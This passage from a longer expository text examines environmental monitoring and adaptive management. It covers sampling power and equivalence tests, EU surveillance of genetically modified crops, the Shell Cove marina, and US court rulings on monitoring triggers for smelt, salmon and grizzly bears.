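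If it is an experiment, the ethics of medical research offer a starting point. Informed consent, the usual rule for patients, does not transfer well. It would give every person near a proposed chemical plant a veto, and it presupposes information about the risks that nobody yet has. So van de Poel went through three codes for research on human subjects, worked out which broader principles lay behind their rules, and adapted them into sixteen conditions. Those that bear most directly on monitoring are:

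- The experimenters have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits.
- They monitor the data and the risks, with attention to privacy.
- They are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment.
- They contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible.
- They scale up gradually, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more.
- They keep the set-up flexible, so that society does not become locked in to the technology.
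- Harm is reversible or, failing that, the people harmed receive compensation.

Other conditions cover what the expected-value calculation leaves out. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, the people exposed should have a say in it and be able to withdraw, and the hazards and benefits should be shared fairly.

The requirement to exhaust other ways of learning matches the economists' distinction between independent and dependent learning. If a laboratory test could answer the question, the activity should not be tried on society to find out. Containment and gradual scaling reduce the loss that monitoring fails to prevent. In the worked example, a pilot one-tenth the size might lose 5 instead of 50, but it would earn only 1 if safe, and its monitoring might cost nearly as much as before. The pilot would probably lose money on its own, so its value lies in what it reveals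 about the full project.

It also matters that someone is both able and willing to stop the activity. A company may have a valve that shuts off its effluent in a minute, but a government that depends on the company's taxes may never order it closed.

Van de Poel treats the sixteen conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and explicitly not as a checklist. This is sensible because few real projects would meet all of them. For example, people who live beside a river cannot withdraw from exposure to a mill's effluent without moving house. But because the conditions can be overridden, two careful officials could apply the framework to the same project and disagree.

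Courts have to be more definite. In the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Sustain Our Sounds Incorporated v The New Zealand King Salmon Company* (2014), the judges considered whether salmon farms could go ahead under adaptive management. Giles and Barton, in *Adaptive Management Under the RMA*, set out the four factors that the Court accepted for the case:

- There is good baseline information about the place.
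- The conditions of approval provide for effective monitoring with appropriate indicators.
- Thresholds trigger remedial action before the effects become too damaging.
- It is possible to remedy the effects before they become irreversible.

These are close to the premises of the general argument, plus the baseline. The farms met them partly because the conditions required a baseline report before the company could stock any fish.

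### Does a promise to monitor make bad approvals easier?

The main objection to going ahead with monitoring is that a promise to monitor can lead an authority to approve a doubtful project it would otherwise have refused. In the worked example, the project is worth −2 without monitoring, so the authority refuses it. The applicant then submits a monitoring plan and estimates *d* at 0.8, which makes the project worth 3.4, so the authority approves it. If *d* is really 0.2, the project is worth −1.4, and refusing it would have been better.

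The applicant has an obvious reason to be optimistic about *d*, and the authority often does too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes an argument by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that, for resources such as fisheries, political pressure tends to favour a larger catch when nobody knows how much a stock can sustain. Giles and Barton warn that adaptive management should never be a way to push through applications that are not ready for a decision, and courts have found agencies using later monitoring to put off questions they should have settled first. None of these works measures how often a promise of monitoring leads an authority to approve what it would otherwise have refused. The objection therefore rests on strong incentives and individual cases.

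The usual reply, that refusal also has drawbacks and teaches nothing, is correct about the drawbacks. Refusing the project in the example gives up an 80 percent chance of gaining 10, and in practice something else usually continues in its place. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares nuclear power with coal. The Chernobyl disaster killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and projections put later deaths from cancer at about 4,000. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. This comparison leaves out harms other than deaths, such as the loss of the evacuated land, but a government that refused nuclear power on safety grounds and burned coal instead would have made a choice that killed many people.

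Researchers can still learn about a project after it is refused. They can study the site, the materials and similar projects elsewhere, though they can't observe how the finished project would behave at full size. Article 5.7 obliges governments to do this kind of research when they restrict a product on weak evidence.

The reply is therefore a good argument against refusing everything uncertain, but not for approving a project whose monitoring is unlikely to work. To protect itself, the authority can estimate *d* from how well monitoring worked at similar projects rather than from the applicant's plan. It can also approve a smaller first stage and make the next one depend on the results. If an applicant cannot say before approval what people will measure and what they will do about a bad result, the authority has no basis for assuming *d* is high.

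### Slow, irreversible and very rare harms

The objection is stronger when harms are slow to appear. The European Commission observes that when effects surface ten or twenty years after exposure, people can reduce the risk only at the time of exposure. If a factory's emissions cause a disease after twenty years, doctors who count cases will eventually detect the problem, but too late to protect the people exposed in the meantime. Monitoring helps only if it can measure something that appears earlier, such as the chemical in people's blood. Even decades of experience may be too short. Van de Poel notes that more than fifty years of nuclear power reveal little about storing its waste safely for up to 10,000 years.

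Waiting does not solve this problem either, because the effects of twenty years of exposure can only be observed in people who have been exposed for that long. Refusal is reasonable if the possible harm is severe. Otherwise it may be best to keep the number of people exposed small for much longer than the applicant would like.

Monitoring can help prevent irreversible harm only if there is a warning stage. A fish population usually declines before it disappears, and managers who notice the decline may be able to reverse it. This is why part of the New Zealand test is whether people can remedy effects *before* they become irreversible. Without a warning stage, the project in the example is worth −3 however good the monitoring is, so a promise to monitor should not count in its favour.

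The authority might still approve the project for other reasons. If the chance of harm were below one in six, the project's expected value would be positive even without monitoring. But that calculation assumes that a large enough benefit could make up for the loss of a species, and many people would reject that assumption. The New Zealand judges took a similar view when they said that even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species might rule out adaptive management, while a larger risk of less serious harm might not.

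Very rare disasters are hard to learn about from experience, because most people who run a system will never see one. Suppose a type of plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic failure each year. A single plant then has a 97 percent chance of running for thirty years without one. If the true risk were ten times higher, that chance would still be 74 percent. Thirty years without a failure would reassure almost everyone, even though it is only weak evidence that the risk is the lower of the two.

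Civil aviation and nuclear power have coped with this better than Collingridge expected. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, engineers built in several layers of protection so that one failure would not lead to the next, and operators closely track minor failures, which are common enough to learn from. The safety comes mainly from precautions taken before the plant opens, and monitoring checks that they still work. If an authority instead relied on the thirty clean years to license a thousand more plants, it could expect about one catastrophe a year at the lower risk and about ten at the higher.

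## What must a monitoring plan specify if it is to detect harm?

A monitoring plan must specify what question the measurements will answer, what result would prove a prediction wrong, and how many measurements people must take, where and for how long, to detect a harm that matters. The last of these is the easiest to leave out. One calculation about when to go ahead assumed that sampling has a 0.7 chance of detecting harm. That chance depends on the plan, and a plan that looks reasonable, with a year of data before opening and a year after, can have a chance of 0.23.

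The International Association for Impact Assessment, a professional body, publishes principles for follow-up. The current version, *Impact Assessment Follow-up* (Arts and Morrison-Saunders, 2022), lists 15. Under these principles, a programme should state the objective of each activity, start early in the assessment, continue for the life of the project, use performance criteria set in advance, publish its results and account for other sources of stress on the same place. *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles* (Morrison-Saunders and Arts, 2024) explains how to apply each principle, using advice from a panel of 13 specialists. The principles and the guidance rest on the judgement of experienced practitioners, and nobody involved compared projects that followed the principles with projects that did not.

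### The question, the prediction and the indicator

"Monitor noise" is too vague an objective. Morrison-Saunders and Arts give the example of a highway builder who puts up noise barriers and then measures the noise that residents hear behind them. This checks both whether the builder put up the barriers as promised and whether they help. Morrison-Saunders and Arts say each objective should be written in plain, unambiguous language and should note the relevant standard and any important gap in knowledge.

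The plan then needs a prediction that could turn out to be false, such as "The index of river life 500 metres below the outfall will fall by less than 5 points in the first five years." Auditors could not check many predictions because they were too vague. The plan should also state how close the result must be for the prediction to count as accurate. Morrison-Saunders and Arts, for example, suggest within 10 percent of the predicted value.

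A monitoring plan should also cover predictions about mitigation. Benkendorff (1999) argues in *The need for more stringent requirements in Environmental Impact Assessment* that novel mitigation methods should always be monitored. The leaking liners at the American mines suggest that familiar methods should be monitored too.

An indicator is what people measure to find out about an effect. A single species has many possible indicators. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 October 2002 establishing guidance notes supplementing Annex VII* (2002), which covers genetically modified organisms, lists population size, growth rate, total mass, breeding effort and genetic diversity, among others. These are not interchangeable. For instance, the trout test at Canadian pulp mills does not detect slower growth.

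Some indicators also fluctuate so much that a real change is hard to detect. In 1994, the ecologists Osenberg, Schmitt and colleagues examined this with data from a study of waste water from oil production off southern California. Measurements of individual animals, such as their growth, were more likely to detect an effect than counts of populations or readings of water chemistry. Few of the counts and chemical readings would have had an adequate chance of detecting one in the time most studies have. But the public probably cares more about how many fish there are than about how fast a mussel grows, so a plan may need one indicator that is sensitive and another that people value.

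### The baseline, the comparison sites and the timetable

The Council's guidance requires people to establish a baseline before they try to detect any change. The baseline also needs to be fair. Some genetically modified crops tolerate a weedkiller, so farmers can spray the whole field. Comparing such a field with an unsprayed meadow would overstate the crop's harm to wild plants, because farmers spray conventional crops too. The guidance therefore suggests counting the weedkiller used on conventional crops as part of the baseline.

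Comparison sites, or reference areas, must resemble the affected site in environment and use. The guidance allows monitoring the affected and comparison sites in parallel as an alternative to a baseline, especially where conditions change quickly. This is weaker than having a baseline as well, because any difference between the sites may predate the activity. Sampling should also extend as far as the effects do. Morrison-Saunders and Arts warn against stopping at the site fence or the local administrative border.

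When and how often to sample depends on the effect. The effects of pollen transfer can be seen only after a crop has flowered, but a surveyor should also visit beforehand to see which related wild plants grow nearby. Building a wind farm may call for continuous sampling of water and air, but once it is running, it makes more sense to look for dead birds and bats.

How long monitoring must last depends on how slowly the harm could develop. The Council's guidance says that the relevant effects of microbes that clean up polluted soil might take days or months. Those of some crops could take years. Insects may need many generations of exposure to a crop's toxin before resistance becomes common. If an organism is likely to persist in the environment, monitoring may have to outlast the permit.

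### Data quality, reports and the rule for ending

A plan should specify the methods for sampling and analysis and their detection limits. If a laboratory cannot measure a pollutant below 2 micrograms per litre, its tests cannot show that a river meets a standard of 1. The Council's guidance recommends standard recording sheets where several people collect the data. It also recommends that the plan set out how a company will get information back from consultants and users.

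The plan also has to set dates for reports. EU law requires companies to report on genetically modified organisms but, according to the guidance, sets no deadline. Morrison-Saunders and Arts add that the data should be in common file formats so that other people can reanalyse them. A spreadsheet is much more useful for this than a chart in a PDF.

A plan also needs a rule for when monitoring can stop. Morrison-Saunders and Arts recommend recording when the project has fully met an objective, so that people can stop monitoring it. This works well for replanting, where the objective might be a canopy as dense as that of the surrounding forest, but it is harder to apply to harm. A rule that lets a company stop "after three years without a significant effect" rewards poor sampling, which seldom finds a significant effect. A better rule would let the company stop once the data rule out an effect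 large enough to matter. The Council's guidance also describes a middle course, in which monitoring can concentrate on delayed and indirect effects after a long period without immediate ones.

### The Shell Cove marina

In *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues (2019) turned an earlier version of the principles into 24 questions and tried them on Shell Cove, a $1.5 billion marina development on the coast of New South Wales built by the local council and a property company. Its original impact statement, from 1995, ran to about 900 pages. The expected impacts included threats to wildlife (mainly marine animals), acid from disturbed soils, poor water quality, noise and dust. Construction began in 2012 or 2013.

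Working from public documents, the researchers answered "yes" to seven questions, "partially" to ten and "no" to two. They could not judge the other five, including whether the regulator was making sure that follow-up took place.

The contractor monitored air, water, noise, vibration, blasting and acid soils every month, using methods from state rules, and the project earned a "yes" for appropriate and well-defined methods. But Pinto and colleagues found little or no evidence of biological or social monitoring during construction, although effects on marine wildlife were among the main impacts expected. More than a decade before construction started, Benkendorff had called for stricter monitoring guidelines, using Shell Cove as an example of how tight budgets can lead ecological consultants to choose unsuitable methods and collect inaccurate data. The project therefore had a doubtful biological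 baseline and hardly any later measurements to compare with it.

Pinto and colleagues took the absence of reports of major damage as a sign that management had been effective during early construction. That inference is reasonable for noise and dust but not for marine animals, because a decline could easily have gone unreported if nobody was counting them.

None of the 24 questions covers whether the sampling could detect an effect of a size that matters, and none specifically covers the baseline. A strict evaluator could raise both under "appropriate and well-defined methods", but at Shell Cove following the state's rules was enough. The study was a trial of the questions with only one evaluator, and Pinto and colleagues recommend using at least two. The questions are a good way to find out whether a programme is complete and well organised, but finding out whether it can detect harm also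 requires some calculation.

### Looking for effects that nobody predicted

EU law on genetically modified organisms deals with unpredicted effects more explicitly than most environmental law. Under Annex VII of *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), monitoring aims both to confirm that the risk assessment's assumptions about harm are correct and to identify harm not anticipated in the assessment.

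Case-specific monitoring serves the first aim. The company selects a risk from the assessment, chooses what to measure, and sets a period in which to get an answer. According to the Council's guidance, a risk belongs in this part of the plan only if monitoring could help confirm or reject an assumption about it. If the assessment finds no risk or a negligible one, the company may not need case-specific monitoring. This is often true of crops that Europeans import and process but do not grow.

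General surveillance serves the second aim, and every plan should include it. The guidance describes it as a "look - see" approach, based largely on routine observation over a longer time and possibly a wider area. Farmers and crop advisers already check fields for weeds, pests and disease, so a seed company can ask them to report anything unusual. Plans can also use existing wildlife surveys and soil monitoring. EFSA's *Guidance on the Post-Market Environmental Monitoring (PMEM) of genetically modified plants* (2011), a consultation draft from the EU's food safety agency, proposed making this surveillance part of general environmental monitoring and setting up central offices to receive the data.

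MON 810, a maize that produces a protein toxic to caterpillars called corn borers, shows how the two can work together. The main predicted risk is that the insects will become resistant. To slow this, farmers plant refuges, which are areas of ordinary maize where susceptible insects survive and breed with any resistant ones. In its review of the 2021 monitoring, EFSA reported that Portuguese farmers complied fully with the refuge rules and Spanish farmers only partly. Tests on corn borers from north-eastern Spain showed no sign of resistance. But MON 810 plants in a field trial in the Spanish province of Girona suffered unexpected damage, which may mean that resistance genes are present there.

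EFSA's *Assessment of the 2022 post-market environmental monitoring report* (2024) found no evidence of harm from the maize and high compliance with the refuge rules, though compliance remained uncertain in some areas where fields are clustered. The damage in Girona is a good reason to keep examining plants in fields as well as insects in laboratories.

General surveillance has no definite question or matched comparison, so people who notice a change usually cannot tell what caused it. If a farmer reports fewer skylarks, the cause might be the crop, the weather or a new road. The directive therefore calls for further assessment whenever somebody observes a change.

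The EU has since narrowed the range of plants these duties cover. GMP+ International's *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted* (2026) explains that a June 2026 regulation treats one category of plants made with newer genetic techniques as equivalent to conventionally bred ones. When the regulation starts to apply in July 2028, these plants will not count as genetically modified organisms, so the monitoring rules for those organisms will not cover them. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly (2026) describes a continuing requirement for environmental monitoring plans for plants in the second category. The case for exempting the first category is that breeders could have produced similar plants anyway, which is less reassuring about unexpected risks than about expected ones.

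### Separating the project from everything else

River life below a factory might decline because of the factory's discharge, a drought or a change in farming. Researchers use a before-after-control-impact (BACI) design to tell these apart. They measure the affected site and a control site, both before and after the activity begins. The estimated effect is the change at the affected site minus the change at the control site.

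Suppose that a team samples an index of river life every month, upstream and downstream of a new discharge, and gets these averages:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream (affected) | 68 | 57 | −11 |
| Upstream (control) | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| Downstream minus upstream | −2 | −7 | −5 |

The estimated effect of the discharge is −11 − (−6) = −5. A team that sampled only downstream would have attributed the entire fall of 11 to the discharge, although there was also a fall of 6 upstream. A team that sampled both sites but started after the discharge began would have found a gap of 7 without knowing that 2 points of it predated the discharge.

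The calculation assumes that the two sites would have changed by the same amount without the discharge. If a farm starts spreading manure between them in the same year, the estimate will include the manure's effect. The control site also has to be unaffected by the discharge. At Fray Bentos the river sometimes runs backwards, so a sampling point just upstream of the pulp mill could receive some of the mill's effluent, and the design would then understate the harm.

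Several control sites are better than one, as the ecologist A. J. Underwood argued in the early 1990s, because any two sites will diverge somewhat even if neither is disturbed. With only one control, researchers can mistake this ordinary divergence for an impact, whereas four or five let them see whether the affected site changed more than undisturbed sites usually do. Morrison-Saunders and Arts mention BACI in a single tip, where they advise linking the baseline studies to the later monitoring. The tip deserves more prominence, since nobody can go back and collect the "before" data.

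### How many samples are enough?

The monthly differences between the two sites will not stay at exactly −2 and then drop to exactly −7. They will jump around. Suppose that their standard deviation, a measure of this scatter, is 10 points, and that a fall of 5 is large enough to matter. The number of monthly samples needed in each period is then

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 5² ≈ 63

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of 5. The factor of 2 is needed because the before and after averages are both uncertain.

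Sixty-three months is more than five years, and the team needs that long both before and after the discharge begins. Few developers would wait. These are the chances with less data:

| Monthly samples before | Monthly samples after | Chance of detecting a fall of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 23% |
| 12 | 63 | 35% |
| 12 | No limit | 41% |
| 36 | 36 | 56% |
| 63 | 63 | 80% |

The third row shows that later sampling cannot make up for a short baseline. With only one year of baseline data, the team would be more likely than not to miss the effect, even if it sampled the river for a century afterwards.

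The decision to approve a project depends on these chances. In the worked decision, going ahead made sense only if the chance of catching the harm in time was above 0.375. If the harm is a fall of 5, a plan with 12 samples on each side falls below that threshold even if the regulator always acts. A plan with 63 on each side meets it if the regulator acts soon enough at least 47 percent of the time. But by the time those samples are collected, the discharge has been running for five years, and much of the damage may already have happened.

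Twelve samples on each side give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of about 11. But only an estimated fall of 8 or more would count as statistically significant, so if the true fall is 5, the team will either miss it or overestimate it.

These figures assume that each month's sample is independent of the others. Usually it is not, since a river in poor condition in May is likely to be in poor condition in June. If each monthly difference has a correlation of 0.3 with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional month, 63 samples carry only as much information as about 34 independent ones. The power drops from 80 to 54 percent, and restoring it would take nearly ten years of sampling in each period. Weekly sampling would help less than the number of extra samples suggests, because samples taken closer together tend to be more alike.

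Reducing the scatter is often cheaper than taking more samples. Halving the standard deviation to 5 cuts the number of samples required from 63 to 16. A better-matched control site or a steadier indicator might achieve some of that reduction in scatter.

An authority can also accept more false alarms. If it looks only for falls and tolerates a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, 12 samples on each side have 48 percent power, about double the original figure. The usual 5 percent is a convention from scientific research, where a false discovery is embarrassing. A regulator has to weigh the cost of investigating a harmless factory against the damage from missing a harmful one, and 5 percent need not always be the right balance. Canadian guidance for the studies at pulp mills recommends a 10 percent risk for both false alarms and missed effects. It also sets in advance how large a difference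 matters, such as 25 percent in the relative size of a fish's reproductive organs.

Many real programmes fall far short, and even a well-established one can be more likely to miss a catastrophic decline than to detect it. In 2007 the marine biologist Barbara Taylor and colleagues assessed American surveys of marine mammals. They estimated that, at their recent frequency and precision, the surveys would miss a halving of a population over 15 years 72 percent of the time for large whales, 78 percent for dolphins and porpoises, and 90 percent for beaked whales, which spend most of their time deep under water. For seals and sea lions counted on land, which is much easier, the figure was 5 percent. These surveys cover whole populations, so the percentages do not apply to monitoring a single project such as a mine or a mill.

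### Harms that are too rare to see

Some harms are events, such as a dam failure or a severe reaction to a medicine, and people may observe a great many uses without seeing one. If no events occur in *n* uses, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*. For example, after 3,000 uses with no events, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

To see why, suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The chance of one safe use is 0.999, so the chance of 3,000 in a row is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.) A rate of 1 in 1,000 is compatible with a trial that found no injuries, but it would mean about a thousand injuries if a million people then used the product.

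The rule assumes that the uses are independent and alike, and that people notice and report every event. If they report only half, the plausible rate doubles to 1 in 500. Testing only on healthy adults reveals little about the rate in children.

Tests on corn borers have a similar problem. Suppose that an insect survives on the maize only if it inherits a resistance gene from both parents, and that the insects mate at random. A laboratory tests 1,000 caterpillars and none survives. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 1,000 caterpillars could still have two copies of the gene. The share of gene copies that are resistant could then be as high as the square root of 0.003, or 5.5 percent, and about one caterpillar in ten would carry a single copy, which the test would not detect. A clean laboratory result can therefore be consistent with suspicious damage in a nearby field.

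Harm is even harder to detect when it also has other causes. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 gets a certain illness each year, and that a product doubles that rate among its users. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need to follow about 23,500 people who use the product and as many who do not.

### Why "no significant effect" is not evidence of safety

An ordinary significance test assumes that the activity has no effect and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong. A report of "no significant effect" can therefore mean either that the river is unharmed or that the monitoring was too sparse to detect the harm. In the river example with 12 samples on each side, a discharge that really lowers the index by 5 points will produce this result 77 percent of the time.

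The range of plausible effects is much more informative. Suppose the team with 12 samples on each side estimates a fall of 4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) from a fall of 12 to a rise of 4. The result is "not significant", but the data are compatible with more than twice the harm that matters, so they do not show that the discharge was safe.

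The ordinary test also gives the operator a bad incentive, because taking fewer samples makes a finding of no harm more likely.

Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The test presumes that the activity causes at least as much harm as the authority has decided matters, and the operator has to produce data that rule this out. In the river example, the operator passes only if the data exclude a fall of 5 or more, with a 5 percent risk of passing wrongly. (Since only falls matter here, this is a one-sided version, which statisticians usually call a non-inferiority test.)

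| | 12 samples before and after | 63 samples before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test: a discharge that causes a fall of 5 gets a clean report | 77% | 20% |
| Equivalence test: a discharge that causes a fall of 5 passes | 5% | 5% |
| Equivalence test: a harmless discharge passes | 34% | 88% |

Under the equivalence test, poor sampling no longer helps a harmful discharge pass, and a company with a clean factory has reason to pay for better data. The EU already requires an equivalence test before it approves genetically modified food. Since 2013, its rules have required two comparisons of a new crop's composition, one for differences from its conventional counterpart and one for equivalence to varieties already on the market.

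The main objection to this rule comes from the last row of the table. With a year of data on each side, two out of three harmless discharges would fail. If failing meant closure, the rule would shut down many harmless factories, and small companies would find the sampling hardest to afford. It seems fairer to require the operator to keep paying for monitoring after a failure until the data are good enough. That would also give plans a rule for when monitoring can end, which many of them need.

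The result of an equivalence test also depends on the margin, and almost anyone can pass if the authority sets it at 15 points. The margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which no statistical method can settle, so the authority should set it before anyone sees the data. For very rare harms the test may be impossible in practice, because showing that a disaster happens less than once in 100,000 uses would take about 300,000 uses without one.

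### What cheap surveillance can still find

One could reasonably object that hardly any project will ever have ten years of monthly samples, and that the harms people most regret were seldom subtle. Cheap monitoring usually detects large effects. In the river example, 12 samples on each side would detect a fall of 20 points more than 99 percent of the time. Complaints can also reveal harm. Pinto and colleagues describe a system in Hong Kong in which residents report what they observe, and the developer must find out whether the project is responsible and, if so, fix the problem, whether or not the impact statement predicted it.

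The decline of South Asia's vultures shows how broad observation can detect unexpected harm. In the 1990s ornithologists counting birds at Keoladeo National Park in India found that two vulture species had declined by more than 95 percent in about a decade. No one was monitoring the cause, because no one suspected it. In 2004 Oaks and colleagues traced vulture deaths in Pakistan to diclofenac, a painkiller that farmers gave to cattle and that destroyed the kidneys of vultures feeding on the carcasses. India, Pakistan and Nepal banned its veterinary use in 2006.

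Simple counts revealed a disaster that no list of predictions would have included, but only after most of the birds were dead, and identifying the drug took several more years. Broad surveillance works best when the harm is large, visible and unusual, and when there are old counts to compare with the new ones. It would probably not detect a 5-point fall in a river index or a small rise in a common illness.

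The reply is therefore right about surprises, but it doesn't justify weak tests of the risks that the assessors identified. In its guidance, the Council asks companies to consider the cost-effectiveness of both kinds of monitoring. It would be sensible to spend most of the sampling budget on the one or two predicted harms that would change the decision, and to take enough samples to detect them. Farmers, anglers and birdwatchers can cover much of the rest at little cost. If the developer cannot afford enough samples for even one serious harm, the authority should find that out before it approves the project.

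## What must happen when monitoring finds a problem?

Someone has to respond before most of the damage is done. A sound plan therefore specifies, before approval, which measured value triggers a response and what the response will be. Many plans specify neither. In the worked decision, the regulator had a 0.5 chance of acting soon enough after sampling detected harm, and that chance depends heavily on what people committed to before any harm was detected. Much of the evidence about such commitments comes from the United States, where opponents of dams, gas fields and grazing permits have repeatedly asked judges to decide whether a promise to monitor and adjust is good enough.

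### Adaptive management and its weaker versions

The usual name for that promise is adaptive management, an idea that the ecologist C. S. Holling set out in a 1978 book. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, take their description of it from the US Department of the Interior. Managers go round a cycle:

1. They set an objective that somebody can measure.
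2. They list different ways of meeting it and predict the result of each.
3. They carry out one or more of these.
4. They monitor the results.
5. They compare the results with the predictions, revise their understanding and change what they do. Then they start again.

Suppose the managers of a dam want 2,000 young trout per kilometre of river and predict that a large release of water each spring will produce them. After three years they count 1,200. They have to change the release and work out why the prediction failed. If the water was too warm, releasing more of it could leave even fewer trout.

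Adaptive management is active when managers run it as an experiment. They might release water in spring on some rivers and in autumn on others, leave a few similar rivers alone as controls, and repeat the comparison over several years. In the passive form, which is more common, they pick the option that looks best, monitor it and adjust. If trout recover after a change, though, managers can't be sure the change caused it. Some plans fall in between, such as Rocky Mountain National Park's plan for its elk, which damage the vegetation. The plan includes control plots, and if the plants have not improved after five years, the park will try more fencing, fertility control and possibly wolves.

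The law professors Robert Fischman and J. B. Ruhl use the name "AM-lite" for a weaker version of adaptive management, in which an agency promises to monitor and adjust but skips the steps that would let it learn. Schultz and Nie found that most of the plans they studied were contingency plans, such as improving deer habitat if the deer decline, whether or not anyone knows why. Managers who work this way can keep repeating a remedy that does not address the cause.

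A contingency plan that specifies a definite response may protect a river better than a well-designed experiment whose results nobody has to act on. Many of the American plans lacked both a definite response and a well-designed experiment.

### How often judges reject the plans

In 2010 Ruhl and Fischman analysed 31 federal court decisions that directly addressed whether an agency's adaptive management was lawful. Schultz and Nie report that the agencies lost more than half of these cases. They often lost because they wanted flexibility but had to show that they would meet standards in statutes, regulations or their own earlier plans. Ruhl and Fischman also found that adaptive management often suits large plans better than small projects, because managers of a large area have more remedies available.

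In the rulings described below, the plans that failed tended to have one or more of three defects:

- They had no clear objectives or no clear method of monitoring.
- They set no threshold, the measured value at which a response becomes due.
- They did not define the action that would follow.

The agencies' record in court does not show how many American plans are defective, because litigated cases are not representative. People sue over plans that look weak and matter enough to justify a lawyer's fees, so poor plans for obscure streams and good plans that nobody opposes may never reach a judge. Judges also review documents and do not measure fish populations. The list of defects is more useful than the share of cases lost, because it shows what opponents were able to prove was missing from the plans.

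### The smelt and the salmon

Two rulings by the same judge show how much the defined action matters. In California's Central Valley, a federal system of dams and canals supplies water to about 30 million people and shares some facilities with a state system. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to take actions likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species, and a wildlife agency issues a "biological opinion" on whether each action is likely to do so. The two systems needed one opinion for the delta smelt, a small fish, and another for salmon and steelhead.

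The smelt opinion had triggers based on factors including the previous year's fish count and the estimated length of the spawning season. But if one tripped, the only response was that a working group could meet if it saw a need, then recommend changes that a separate management team could adopt or reject. In 2007 Judge Oliver Wanger held that this was too uncertain and unenforceable to support the conclusion that the pumps would not jeopardise the smelt. Protective measures had to be "reasonably specific, certain to occur, and capable of implementation".

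He took those words from a 2002 ruling about Fort Huachuca, an army base in Arizona. The army had promised to spend three years developing a plan to save water across the surrounding area, much of which it did not control. The promise included no water-use targets or dates. The army also proposed to monitor which conservation projects people had carried out, but the judge pointed out that a meaningful analysis would have to measure the water.

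The salmon opinion set a numerical limit of 56 degrees Fahrenheit (about 13 degrees Celsius) on the water temperature in part of the river system. If the water got warmer, the operators had to look for other ways to comply, and the government had to reopen the biological opinion before making that year's decisions on water deliveries. These terms were legally binding, and in 2008 Wanger accepted them.

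Judge Wanger did not accept the rest of the biological opinion. In *Pacific Coast Federation of Fishermen's Associations v. Gutierrez* (Wanger, 2008), the government conceded that the opinion had failed to consider climate change, among other flaws, and he threw it out (Earthjustice, *Judge Tosses Biological Opinion for Salmon and Steelhead in California*). Good triggers can't make up for a bad assessment or a lack of cold water. In the drought of 2014, under a later opinion that also used a 56-degree limit, the reservoir behind Shasta Dam ran short of cold water, and only about one in twenty winter-run salmon eggs survived to become young fish.

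### Bears, dams and a threat that nobody tied to a response

The US Fish and Wildlife Service removed Yellowstone's grizzly bears from the endangered species list in 2007, relying on a strategy that aimed to keep the population above 500. In 2009 a district judge restored the bears' protection. He objected that the strategy did not specify how to keep the population at 500, and that monitoring alone would do nothing for the bears.

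In 2011 the appeal court disagreed with him on this and found the legal protections adequate. The Service still lost, over the decline of whitebark pine, whose seeds the bears eat. It had argued that adaptive management would deal with the consequences. Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Lower Court Decision for Strike Rule Delisting Grizzly Bears* quotes the court's call for "more specific management responses, tied to more specific triggering criteria". Glicksman and Page (2022), in *Adaptive Management and NEPA*, note that the court recognised that the monitoring was intensive. However, the Service had not designed it to respond to the loss of food.

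The Columbia River ruling of the same year gives more reason to doubt triggers, because the plan in that case had quite elaborate ones. The Endangered Species Act protects 13 groups of salmon and steelhead in the river's basin, and judges had already rejected several opinions on the federal dams there. In 2009 the government added two triggers based on a four-year average of returning wild adults. The first, an early warning, would trip if the average fell to a level that, based on past data, it had only a 20 percent chance of going below. The second, for a "significant decline", used a 10 percent chance instead and would lead to rapid responses in how the agencies ran the dams, controlled predators, limited fishing and used hatcheries.

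Washington, Idaho and Montana defended this plan. Oregon replied that the triggers would be met only after the fish had declined to dangerous levels, and would then lead to more plans and studies. Although the thresholds were precise, Judge James Redden rejected the opinion in 2011 because it identified no specific and verifiable mitigation after 2013. He wrote that an agency may list actions and modify them later, but may not "simply promise to figure it all out in the future".

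### Why looser plans survived

Other judges have accepted plans that look no firmer than the one for the smelt. The leading case is *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010), about a gas field in Wyoming with some 2,000 new wells planned over thirty to fifty years. The Bureau of Land Management, which runs much of the federal land in the American West, set goals for monitoring but left many specific decisions until companies applied to drill particular wells. The appeal court in Washington, DC, upheld this approach. It cited a 13-page list of protective measures that officials had to consider for each application, and said that the law does not require "detailed, unchangeable mitigation plans" for such long projects.

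Glicksman and Page describe several similar rulings. In 2010 a judge approved a plan to gradually end the artificial feeding of bison and elk, although the agencies had not yet developed the triggers for doing so. In 2014 another judge approved gas drilling in elk habitat under a plan with seven measurable performance standards. If the project missed a standard, a team would meet to decide whether to use one of six recommended measures. The arrangement that failed for the smelt was similar, since it also allowed a group to meet and do nothing.

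The standards for the elk were clearer, but most of the difference probably comes from the laws involved. The smelt, grizzly and Columbia cases arose under the Endangered Species Act, which forbids a particular result. The gas and feeding cases arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which only requires a procedure for disclosing effects. An agency that has not yet decided what to do can honestly disclose that, but it cannot use the admission to prove that a species will be safe.

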